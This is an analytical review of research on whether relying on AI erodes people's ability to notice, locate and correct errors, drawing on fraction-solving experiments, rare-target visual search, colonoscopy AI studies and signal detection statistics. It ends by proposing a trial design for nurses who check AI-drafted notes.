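The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. The sample kept 185 of 191 people in the AI group and only 120 of 163 in the control group. The second experiment used a pretest without AI to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

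The AI groups skipped more problems than the controls and solved fewer of those they tried. If they had solved every one of the extra problems they skipped, they would have recovered 9 of the 17 points lost in the first experiment, 3 of 6 in the second and 7 of 13 in the third. Skipping therefore explains at most about half of the loss, and probably less, because people tend to skip the problems they find hardest.

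In a test of reviewers, giving up early would look much like losing the ability to correct errors. Objecting to a note takes one click, but correcting it may take several minutes of working out what the dose or formula should be. A nurse who knows as much as ever but has become used to instant answers might object to the same notes as before and leave the correction blank. Her noticing score would stay the same and her correction score would fall, just as if she had forgotten the doses.

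Researchers can tell the two apart by giving the blank items back to her with more time and a payment for each right correction. If she then corrects them, she had stopped trying. Plumb et al. similarly distinguished students who lacked knowledge from students who had it but didn't use it.

Persistence could also affect noticing. If the error is on the fourth page of a discharge summary, a reviewer who gives up on page two will miss it. So falling correction with stable noticing is most likely on short items, which researchers tend to use.

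Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes, and don't know whether the effect lasts a few hours. They suggest that AI resets people's sense of how long a task should take, so that unaided work feels harder. Frustration at losing the assistant without warning could have a similar effect and then wear off. A deskilling study could separate these explanations by waiting a few days after switching off the AI before giving the unaided test, though the wait would also give people some practice at working alone.

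### A trial that found no clear harm

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, got a different result with a similar task. Their 704 UK participants practised ten fraction problems and then attempted six without help. One group practised without AI, one had an ordinary assistant, and three had the assistant with feedback, a reward for using it less, or both. The ordinary-assistant group solved 62 percent of the test problems, and the group without AI solved 65 percent. The ordinary-assistant group's odds of solving a problem were 20 percent lower (odds ratio 0.80), but the confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.42 to 1.51.

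Maier and colleagues did not detect harm, but their result doesn't rule it out. The means and standard deviations of the two groups are consistent with an effect anywhere from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of about 5. The 6-point loss in Liu and colleagues' second experiment is well within that range. That loss was a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, smaller than the 0.30 that Maier and colleagues planned their sample to detect.

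The assistants also differed. Maier and colleagues designed theirs to give guidance by default and the complete answer only on request, and 39 percent of the group with the ordinary assistant asked for a complete answer at least once. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had used theirs mainly to get answers. Those people solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for people who had asked for hints.

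Maier and colleagues likewise found that people who requested more complete answers did worse afterwards. Each 10-percentage-point increase in these requests was associated with 32 percent lower odds of solving a test problem. But weaker participants have more reason to ask for answers. The researchers adjusted for people's confidence in their own ability, but had no measure of their fraction skill before the practice.

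The feedback gives better evidence because the researchers assigned it at random. After each practice problem, it told people how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice. The groups that received it requested fewer complete answers and had about 50 percent higher odds of solving each test problem than the AI groups that didn't. The two-sided interval for that odds ratio, from 0.98 to 2.33, just includes 1, or no effect, but the effect passed the one-sided test that the researchers had registered in advance. If the result holds up, it supports the production half of the third step, since people who solved more of the practice problems themselves kept more of their ability to solve such problems alone.

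None of the fraction experiments asked people to judge an answer. To test the whole argument, researchers could add worked solutions to the final test, half of them with a seeded error, and ask participants whether each was right. If AI use lowered the number of problems people could solve but left d′ for the worked solutions unchanged, that would be the first direct evidence that people can still notice errors after they become less able to solve problems themselves. It would only cover a quarter of an hour of AI use, so it would not show whether the same holds after six months.

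### Sensing an error but failing to trace it

A person may still notice that something is wrong but lose the ability to trace the error, and so fail to correct it. Six of the 15 pilots who said that something was wrong with their heading never diagnosed the problem. They could see that the readings didn't fit together but not which instrument was at fault. Ben was in a similar position when he remarked on Mrs K.'s note.

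Correction is more likely to fall while noticing holds when an expense claim doesn't add up or a program prints the wrong total than when a dose looks odd. To find the cause of a wrong total, the reviewer has to work through the items in some order, remember partial results and rule out possible causes. Users can instead ask an AI system to do this search, as the four programmers who relied on it for debugging did. Reviewers might therefore stop practising the search while still seeing plenty of totals that look wrong.

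Tracing could also fail without any loss of skill. Only 10 of the 16 pilots looked at another heading indicator, though glancing across the cockpit takes no special knowledge. Some of the others may have been too busy flying, and some may have relied on the warning system to identify the unreliable instrument.

Suppose a reviewer takes a test with 20 seeded errors before and after six months of using AI. In the first outcome below, she has forgotten some of the right answers. In the second, she still knows them but has become worse at locating errors. The last column comes from equally difficult items that show her where the error is.

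| | Noticed | Located | Corrected | Corrected with location given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 16 | 15 | 14 | 18 |
| After, answers forgotten | 16 | 15 | 11 | 14 |
| After, tracing worse | 16 | 12 | 11 | 18 |

A study that recorded only noticing and correction would report the same result both times, 16 errors noticed and 11 corrected.

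## Why noticing might fall while correction holds

Noticing could also fall while correction holds. Suppose a nurse knows that arthritis patients take methotrexate once a week, but signs Mrs K.'s note, which says "once a day", because she no longer reads the medication line carefully. When a colleague underlines "once a day", she changes it to "once a week". She would do as well as before on location-given items but worse on ordinary notes.

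Noticing might fall while correction holds because noticing takes repeated effort. A nurse who has given a drug for ten years is unlikely to forget its dose during six months of reading drafts that mention it, but she has to check every note for errors and seldom finds one. Suppose that one draft in fifty contains an error and that comparing a note with the prescription takes 30 seconds. She then spends 25 minutes checking for each faulty draft she could find, and each of the 49 correct drafts gives her another reason to trust the next one. Checking can lapse even if nobody is lazy, because on most days a nurse who skips it signs the same notes in less time.

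The argument has two weak points. Her knowledge, particularly of drugs she rarely encounters, may fade as she checks less, and then both scores would fall. It is also doubtful that a lapsed habit counts as deskilling. If she finds as many errors as before when someone asks her to look, she still has the skill but has stopped using it, much as Plumb et al. separated missing from unused knowledge.

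### Three causes of a lower hit rate

People who notice fewer errors may be searching less, may need more evidence before they object (a stricter criterion), or may have become worse at telling faulty text from sound text (a loss of sensitivity). The table adds reduced searching to the earlier example of the other two causes. Each of the three reviewers objects to only 60 of 100 faulty notes after starting to use AI.

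| | H | F | d′ (approx.) | c (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI use | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Passes a quarter of the notes unread | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| Needs more evidence to object | 0.60 | 0.08 | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| Tells faulty from clean less well | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.29 |

The reviewer who skips notes still reads 75 of the faulty ones and objects to 80 percent of them, or 60. She also reads 75 of the clean ones and objects to 20 percent, or 15. Her d′ over the whole test drops by almost a quarter, though she judges the notes she reads as well as before. A researcher who saw only the hit and false-alarm rates could easily conclude that she had lost some of her ability.

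Software can record which notes she opened and for how long, and her d′ calculated from only the notes she read would again be 1.68. This calculation works if she skips notes at random. If she skips the ones that look routine, selection biases her score, as it does a conditional correction score.

### When targets are rare

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity on noticing mainly with pictures. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when 1 percent of the images did. Other researchers have since found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and breast cancers, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence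 effect*.

Those percentages don't show whether rarity changes the criterion or sensitivity. That also requires false-alarm rates, which Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* reports for a similar task. Twenty observers looked for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and fruit, and half of them could press a key during the next trial to reverse their previous answer. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the average rates of the group without the key.

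| Share of images with a tool | 50% | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools missed, no key | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| False alarms, no key | 0.70% | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| d′, no key (approx.) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| c, no key (approx.) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Tools missed, group with the key, first answers | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Tools missed, group with the key, after reversals | 4% | 10% | 10% |

As tools became rarer, people missed three times as many of them, but their sensitivity (d′) stayed the same and their criterion rose steeply. The false-alarm rates come from only about 7, 4 and 6 false alarms, so the exact match in d′ is partly luck, but a large loss of sensitivity would still have shown.

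The key changed a "no" to a "yes", which this report counts as revising a noticing judgment rather than correcting an error. People used it almost entirely to take back misses, and it cut the miss rate for the rarest tools by 17 percentage points, from 27 percent. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that observers often saw the tool but had already answered "no". The group without the key slowed down after missing a rare tool, by 161 milliseconds on average, without being told they had missed it. Fleck and Mitroff also concluded that prevalence doesn't affect errors when people can correct themselves. Ten people are too few to support that, since the miss rate after reversals was still 10 percent for rare tools and 4 percent for common ones.

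A nurse who signs a note and then wonders whether "once a day" was right is in the same position as those observers. If the software lets her reopen the note, she can correct the error. But Fleck and Mitroff's observers answered in under three seconds on average, whereas a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and the two researchers doubted that misses of this kind explain much in radiology. They cited a radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence.

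Later results from mammography point the other way. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that only three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed expert readers the same cancers twice, once among ordinary clinic cases and once in a set with many cancers. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the readers missed 30 percent in the clinic and 12 percent in the other set. Careful readers with a minute to look therefore also seem to miss more when targets are rare, and a clinician reviewing AI drafts has more in common with them than with people pressing keys every three seconds.

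### Stopping early, doubting more or looking in the wrong place

An unchanged d′ doesn't show what people do differently when targets are rare. Someone who examines fewer objects in each image has fewer chances to find the tool or to mistake a toy for one, so a shorter search can look much like a stricter criterion. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) name three mechanisms in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. People may stop searching sooner, they may demand more evidence before accepting an object as a target, or the target's features may draw their eyes less strongly.

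The faster "no" answers fit the first mechanism, but attempts to make people search longer have mostly failed to remove the effect. It remained when researchers made people wait before answering, and when they used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the display they hadn't yet looked at.

The evidence for a stricter criterion is better. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* notes that people miss rare targets even when they look straight at them. Becker and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Taylor and colleagues stopped asking whether a target was present and told people to pick the object that most resembled one. The effect of rarity disappeared. It came back when Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second question, whether the chosen object was a target. People could pick out the right object but would not call it a target.

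A test that makes reviewers pick a sentence even in notes they approve could help show why they notice fewer errors. If nurses who use AI pick the faulty sentence as often as before but approve more faulty notes, their criterion for flagging a note has probably shifted. If they pick it less often, they have stopped reading closely or have lost some of their ability to spot errors.

Becker and colleagues' experiments support the third mechanism. In the first, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, and 10 percent of the displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays that had a T, and showing people where it was after each answer, raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays without raising false alarms. An eye-tracking experiment then found that the extra displays drew people's gaze towards objects that shared features with the added target, but did not change how many objects people inspected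 or how much evidence they wanted.

That contradicts an earlier experiment by Wolfe's group, which tried seven remedies and found that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the bursts also raised false alarms, which suggests that they made people more willing to say "yes". Becker and colleagues could not easily have detected such a change, because their students raised only two or three false alarms each in a whole block. On the present evidence, rarity clearly makes people less willing to say "yes", and may also make them search for less time and in worse places. For someone checking notes, searching in worse places would mean forgetting that the errors tend to be in the doses.

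### Testing people without waking them up

A test full of errors can hide a decline in noticing. A nurse who usually sees two faulty drafts a week may start reading closely again ten minutes into the test. The researchers would then report that her noticing had held, even though she misses many errors on the ward.

A test that kept errors as rare as they are at work would be very long. If one note in fifty were faulty, a nurse would have to read 1,000 notes to encounter 20 errors, which would take almost 17 hours at a minute a note. Researchers could instead spread the seeded errors through her ordinary work, and at 20 notes a day she would encounter 20 of them in ten weeks. Airport security already does something similar with Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of guns or explosives to the X-rays of real bags and notifies screeners when they have spotted one. In a hospital, the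 software would have to reveal every seeded error, including the missed ones, before the note reached anyone who might act on it.

Seeding errors changes what the method measures, because each seeded error makes errors seem less rare. Becker and colleagues concluded that their extra displays worked by making the target seem more frequent, and that feedback alone didn't explain the gain. Researchers using this method would therefore have to seed so few errors that the nurse's expectations barely change.

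Studies should also vary the kinds of error, since people seem to respond to the rarity of each kind separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players searching luggage for 78 illegal items in a game found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Nurses in a study that seeded only wrong doses would learn to look at doses.

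Telling people how much missed errors matter may not help as much as signal detection theory implies. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* says that people have little voluntary control over how they search for rare things, even when they know those things are important.

### What the eyes did before a miss

Eye tracking can separate the causes more directly. Kundel and Nodine developed this method with radiologists looking for nodules on chest X-rays. They recorded where each radiologist looked and for how long, and used those records to classify every missed nodule.

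| Eye movements | Class of miss | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The gaze never came near the nodule | Not looked at | Less searching |
| The gaze passed over it briefly | Looked at and not recognized | Lower sensitivity |
| The gaze stayed on it or came back to it, but the radiologist didn't report it | Recognized and dismissed | Stricter criterion |

Suppose reviewers miss 20 of 100 seeded errors at baseline and 40 after six months with AI. If nearly all the extra misses are in sentences that nobody looked at, the reviewers are searching less. If they are in sentences that reviewers read twice and then accepted, the reviewers have become more reluctant to object.

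The last column is only approximate. Eye movements don't show recognition directly, so researchers infer it from how long someone looks, and a different cutoff moves misses from one class to another. A radiologist who can't tell a nodule from a blood vessel may also look at it for two seconds, and his miss would be wrongly counted as "recognized and dismissed". Measuring how long he looks at harmless spots would help show whether he dismissed the nodule or couldn't tell it from a vessel, which is another use for clean items.

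Eye tracking can mislead with notes in a way that it doesn't with X-rays. A reviewer may read every word of Mrs K.'s note and never open the prescription. Eye-tracking data from the note would suggest that she looked at the incorrect sentence and didn't recognize the error, when she had never checked the document that would reveal it. Studies of AI output should therefore record which source documents people open as well as what they read. Recording which documents they open is cheaper than eye tracking, and more informative for errors that only the source reveals.

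### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

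In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Whether the AI was on then depended on the examination date. They compared examinations without AI from about three months before the change with those from three months after it. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations, when doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

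| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The 6-point drop in the first two rows has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' sex and age, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower.

The lack of a comparison group is the most serious weakness. No centre went through the same months without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The adjustment for age only separated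 patients over and under 60, so it can't have removed that difference entirely.

The third row of the table adds to the doubt, because detection with AI on was 3 points lower than before the system arrived. If the system helps doctors find adenomas, it should have been higher. Perhaps the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become less attentive even with the AI running. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards a loss of attention, though their data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. They also suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already got worse at working without it.

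*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports the further objection that the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, the same proportion as the detection rate, and the fall missed significance because the number of adenomas varies more from patient to patient. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, is more telling, because it hardly changed (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). If the doctors did miss more, they probably missed the less dangerous growths, or stopped bothering with them.

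The loss was also uneven, with detection falling from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 male doctors. The five women therefore account for about two thirds of the drop. Centres that started high also fell furthest, and Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the best performers lost most, but not why the average of all four centres fell, unless the whole first period was unusually good.

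### Less looking or different looking

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. This is the lapsed-checking argument, but their study didn't measure how doctors searched. It had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. A shorter withdrawal time would have been good evidence of less searching. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance with AI on, but that experiment doesn't show that the change persists once the AI is off.

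Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder reading of the study in a letter with the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They distinguish automation bias, in which a clinician accepts a wrong suggestion at the bedside, from "skill reallocation", in which clinicians gradually practise a task less because a tool does it and attend to something else. An endoscopist might watch each frame less closely but take more care to expose every fold of the bowel. Nobody can check this suggestion against the Polish data, which don't include a measure of how well the bowel was exposed. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

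In remarks quoted by The Hospitalist, the researchers said that the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". In their reply to the letters, they called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real. The reply is the better guide because the study had no comparison group.

### Colonoscopy after the AI has gone

A Norwegian trial found no such drop after the AI was removed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, so this measure doesn't need a laboratory to confirm that the growth was an adenoma.

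| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors (100 to 1,000 colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

A change in the mix of doctors explains why the inexperienced group seems to have kept more than half of what it gained with AI. Three of these doctors, all with low or middling rates, did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, so the better performers count for more in that phase's average. If every doctor had kept the same rate as before AI, the last phase's mix would have produced 35.8 percent, almost the figure observed. The same calculation for the experienced doctors gives 29.0 percent, compared with 27.2 observed, a fall well within chance.

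For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside that interval, so a lasting loss of that size is unlikely for polyps of 5 mm or more. But the measure leaves out smaller polyps, which may be what the Polish doctors missed, since the number of advanced adenomas in Poland did not change.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any effect may therefore fade once the AI is gone. Doctors who had fallen out of the habit of looking would be expected to recover quickly without retraining, unlike doctors who had forgotten what an adenoma looks like. But this reasoning combines two studies from different countries, and neither showed a loss followed by a recovery.

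The Norwegian trial had no comparison group either. The inexperienced doctors did their last examinations about 17 months after their first on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. The classification of individual doctors as "deskilled" or "upskilled" is weak evidence, because one of those doctors had only 14 examinations in the last phase.

### A missed growth and a missed AI error

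In both colonoscopy studies, doctors looked for growths with the AI off. They had no AI statement to check, so the studies don't score whether people notice errors in AI output. The closest parallel in Mrs K.'s case would be a nurse who overlooks a symptom when writing notes herself on a day without AI.

Finding a growth also combines noticing and localization, because a doctor who sees an adenoma knows where it is. Nobody knows how many adenomas the patients had, so researchers can't calculate a hit rate the way they can with seeded errors. The Polish measure counts only confirmed adenomas, so removing a harmless bump doesn't lower a doctor's detection rate. Without a count of false alarms, a fall in that rate could reflect less searching, a stricter criterion or lower sensitivity.

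The equivalent of correction here would be removing the whole growth safely, which neither study scored. The Polish result is therefore often a poor example of noticing that falls while correction holds, since it shows only a possible fall in finding growths. One could guess that doctors with 27 years of experience still remove growths as well as ever, but that guess would rest on common sense, not the data.

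### Doctors who sent faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to checking AI output. Primary care doctors answered patients' messages using AI-generated drafts, some of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 doctors insufficiently addressed the errors, which would be consistent with a group of about twenty.

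"Missed" here means that the doctor did not revise the draft to deal with the error. A doctor who sends a draft unchanged may not have read it, may have read it without noticing the error, or may have had a doubt and let it go. "Insufficiently addressed" is broader and can also include a doctor who changed the right sentence but left it wrong. The doctors probably didn't notice the error in most cases, because these were everyday questions for practising doctors and few people knowingly send a patient a harmful answer, but this is only an inference from the missing revisions.

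Omissions may have made the task harder. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, points out that a reader can recognise a wrong statement on the page but has to realise for herself that something is missing. It also cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Clinicians can therefore catch many errors in some settings, so the two-thirds figure should not be read as a general rate.

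Telling the doctors where the errors were in the drafts they left unrevised would have shown which of them knew the right answer. It still would not have shown deskilling, because a single session has no baseline. The doctors may have checked drafts just as lightly in their first week with the tool, or missed as many errors in letters that a junior colleague drafted before the clinic had any AI.

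## Comparing losses across the three steps

Suppose that nurses noticed 95 percent of seeded errors before six months of AI use and 90 percent afterwards, while their correction rate on items that gave the error's location fell from 60 to 45 percent. Correction seems to have declined three times as much as noticing, by 15 percentage points against 5. If the same figures are converted to log-odds, however, noticing declined more than correction.

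The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The nurses' odds of noticing an error fell from 19:1 to 9:1, a log-odds loss of ln 19 − ln 9, or 0.75. Their odds of correcting one fell from 1.5:1 to about 0.82:1, a loss of 0.61. Other common ways of expressing the losses also give conflicting comparisons.

| Scale | Noticing, 95% to 90% | Correction, 60% to 45% | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
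| Percentage points | 5 | 15 | Correction |
| Share of successes lost | 5% | 25% | Correction |
| Growth in failures | 2.0 times as many | 1.4 times as many | Noticing |
| Log-odds | 0.75 | 0.61 | Noticing |
| z, as used in d′ | 0.36 | 0.38 | About equal |

Percentage points are the right scale for a hospital that wants to know how many more errors will get past its staff. But a larger drop in percentage points doesn't necessarily mean that one skill has declined more than another, because nobody observes skills directly or knows the exact curve that connects each one to a test score.

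Researchers may pick a scale without realising it, because ordinary regression expresses differences in percentage points and logistic regression expresses them in log-odds. Domingue et al. (2022) examine the errors that arise when a statistical model's assumptions don't fit the way an outcome was measured.

### Differences that vanish on another scale

Statisticians call a difference between two differences an interaction. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which people gave fewer right answers after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop was larger in one condition than in the other. Whether people forgot faster in the condition with the larger drop depends on the curve that links the quality of a memory to the chance of a right answer. Loftus drew four possible curves. Under two of them, people forgot faster in that condition. Under another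 they forgot equally fast in both conditions, and under the last they forgot more slowly in the condition with the larger drop.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) illustrate this with a 100 km car journey in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. Both increases are 10 km/h, but they save very different amounts of time, so whether there is an interaction depends on whether the change is measured in speed or time.

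Loftus's imaginary experiment used the same test throughout, but noticing and correction need different tests, each with its own unknown curve, so comparing them leaves even more room for error.

Loftus identified crossovers, in which the order of two conditions reverses, as the interactions that remain under any change of scale that keeps higher scores higher. The nurses' results have no crossover, because both scores fell and noticing stayed above correction throughout. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) give a quick check in the subtitle of *Buy three but get only two*, which says that the smallest effect in a two-by-two comparison is always uninterpretable. Here the two losses add up to 20 points and the two gaps between noticing and correction add up to 80, while the losses differ by only 10. The difference in losses is the smallest effect, so it can't show which skill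 declined more.

Such weak interactions are common. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 significant interactions from one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and found that only four were clear crossovers.

### Ceilings and floors

A test that is too easy or too hard can also hide a loss. Suppose a nurse loses one unit of ability in the simplest item response model. The table shows how her score changes on three kinds of item.

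| Item | Before | After | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (3 units below her original ability) | 95% | 88% | 7 |
| Medium (equal to her original ability) | 50% | 27% | 23 |
| Hard (3 units above her original ability) | 5% | 2% | 3 |

If a study used obvious errors to test noticing and moderately hard ones to test correction, correction scores would fall far more, even if both skills had declined equally. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* describes the same problem in brain stimulation studies, where an effect on one task but not another may only mean that the second task is less sensitive.

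The claim that noticing didn't change is especially weak when almost everyone scores near 100 percent. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that small differences are very hard to detect at the ceiling or at chance level, so a non-significant result there shouldn't count as evidence of no change. They see ceilings and floors as the most visible form of the scale problem, which also arises in the middle of the range.

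Researchers can reduce the problem by testing the items on other nurses first and choosing ones that give similar baseline scores for both steps. If both scores start at 75 percent, and noticing falls to 70 while correction falls to 55, any rescaling that treats the two scores alike will show a larger loss in correction. The tests may still respond differently to the same loss of skill. Researchers can check this by giving both tests to trainees and experienced nurses. Suppose trainees score 20 points lower than experienced nurses on noticing and 40 points lower on correction. The 5-point loss in noticing is then a quarter of the gap on that test, and the 20-point loss in correction is half the gap on the other. This comparison assumes that nurses who lose skill become more like trainees, which is plausible for drug doses but less so for habits of checking.

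Noisy tests cause a similar distortion when researchers divide losses by the spread of scores. If chance accounts for half the variance in noticing scores, a true loss of 0.5 standard deviations will appear as about 0.35. The noticing loss could then look smaller than the correction loss just because the noticing test was shorter and therefore noisier.

### Opposite patterns in two groups

Researchers have much stronger evidence if two groups lose different skills. Suppose they assign nurses at random to one of two AI tools. One highlights suspicious sentences, and the nurse writes the correction. With the other, the nurse looks for errors herself, and the tool rewrites any sentence she marks. After six months, both groups take the same tests without the tools.

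| Tool used for six months | Noticing (d′) | Corrections on location-given items |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights errors | 1.2 | 70% |
| Rewrites sentences | 1.6 | 55% |

Rescaling the scores can change the size of these gaps, but it can't change which group did better on a test. If a single general skill determined both scores, the nurses with the highlighting tool would need less of it to explain their lower d′ and more of it to explain their better corrections. At least two things must therefore differ between the groups. If the highlighting group had done worse on both tests, a single skill could explain the results, however unequal the gaps.

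Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to one brain area (Broca's) impairs speech production and damage to another (Wernicke's) impairs speech comprehension.

Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, compare a psychological test to a barometer to explain why the opposite patterns need weaker assumptions. A researcher who concludes that noticing stayed the same because the noticing score did has to assume that the barometer never sticks, so that even the smallest change in skill changes the score. No real test is that sensitive. With opposite patterns, the barometer may stick as long as it doesn't systematically move the wrong way.

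A related method, state-trace analysis, plots each group's score on one test against its score on the other to test whether a single rising curve could pass through all the points. According to *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, many well-known dissociations between mental processes disappear under this analysis.

Opposite patterns don't prove that noticing and correction depend on separate mental mechanisms. *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that networks without separable parts can also produce double dissociations. A hospital choosing between the two tools needs to know only that each puts a different ability at risk.

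### Fewer errors left at each step

In an ordinary test, researchers also have fewer results at each successive step. Suppose each nurse sees 12 seeded errors, notices 70 percent of them and locates 80 percent of those she notices. On average, she notices 8.4 errors and locates 6.7, so correction is scored on just over half of the errors in the test.

If a nurse's true correction rate is 60 percent, the standard error of her score is about 14 percentage points with 12 attempts and 19 points with 6.7 attempts. Even if all the nurses were equally good at noticing and locating errors, about one in ten would have four attempts or fewer.

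Averaging over many nurses helps, but having fewer correction attempts still makes losses harder to detect. In a study with two groups of 40 nurses, tested before and after, 12 attempts per nurse per test would give researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting a correction loss of about 13 points, assuming nurses differ only by chance. With 6.7 attempts, the loss would have to be about 17 points for the same chance of detection. Nurses who have lost some ability to notice and locate errors will probably attempt even fewer corrections on the final test. If they notice 60 percent of 12 errors and locate 70 percent of those, they will attempt only about five corrections.

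Researchers could restore the average of 12 correction attempts by seeding 22 errors per nurse, but that would make the test nearly twice as long. The correction score would also still have selection bias, because it would cover only the errors each nurse found. Having every nurse try to correct 12 errors whose locations are highlighted avoids both problems, although the highlighting makes lucky guesses more likely. Localization also loses attempts, but asking nurses to pick a sentence in every note, including those they approve, restores all 12.

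No errors drop out of the scoring at the noticing step, but d′ can still be noisy. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate that even 100 faulty and 100 clean cases leave a standard error of about 0.25 in the d′ of reviewers who detect half the errors and raise few false alarms. Increasing the clean cases to 400 reduces it to 0.16. When false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases, so adding clean cases improves the estimate more than adding faulty ones.

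### One full design

To compare losses at the three steps, researchers could randomly assign 300 nurses to spend 26 weeks either writing notes without AI or checking and signing AI drafts. Every nurse would take an unaided test before and after.

The test has two versions, A and B, matched for length, kinds of error and difficulty. Half of each group takes A first and the other half takes B first, so any remaining difference in difficulty cancels out. Within a version, everyone gets the same items.

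| Block | Items | What the nurse does | Primary outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 40 notes, 20 with one seeded error and 20 clean | Rates from 1 to 6 how sure she is that the note contains an error | d′, counting ratings of 4 or more as reports |
| Localization | The same 40 notes | Picks the most doubtful sentence in each, even if she approved the note | Share of the 20 errors placed in the right sentence, corrected for guessing |
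| Correction | 20 other notes, each with an error highlighted | Writes the right version | Share of the 20 corrections graded "right" |

The computer locks each answer, and the correction block comes last. Raters grade the corrections without knowing who wrote them, which group the nurse was in or when she took the test. The researchers write down the three primary outcomes before collecting data. They can also report the response criterion, false alarms, overcorrection and the share of errors in ordinary notes that nurses notice, locate and correct, but should label these as secondary.

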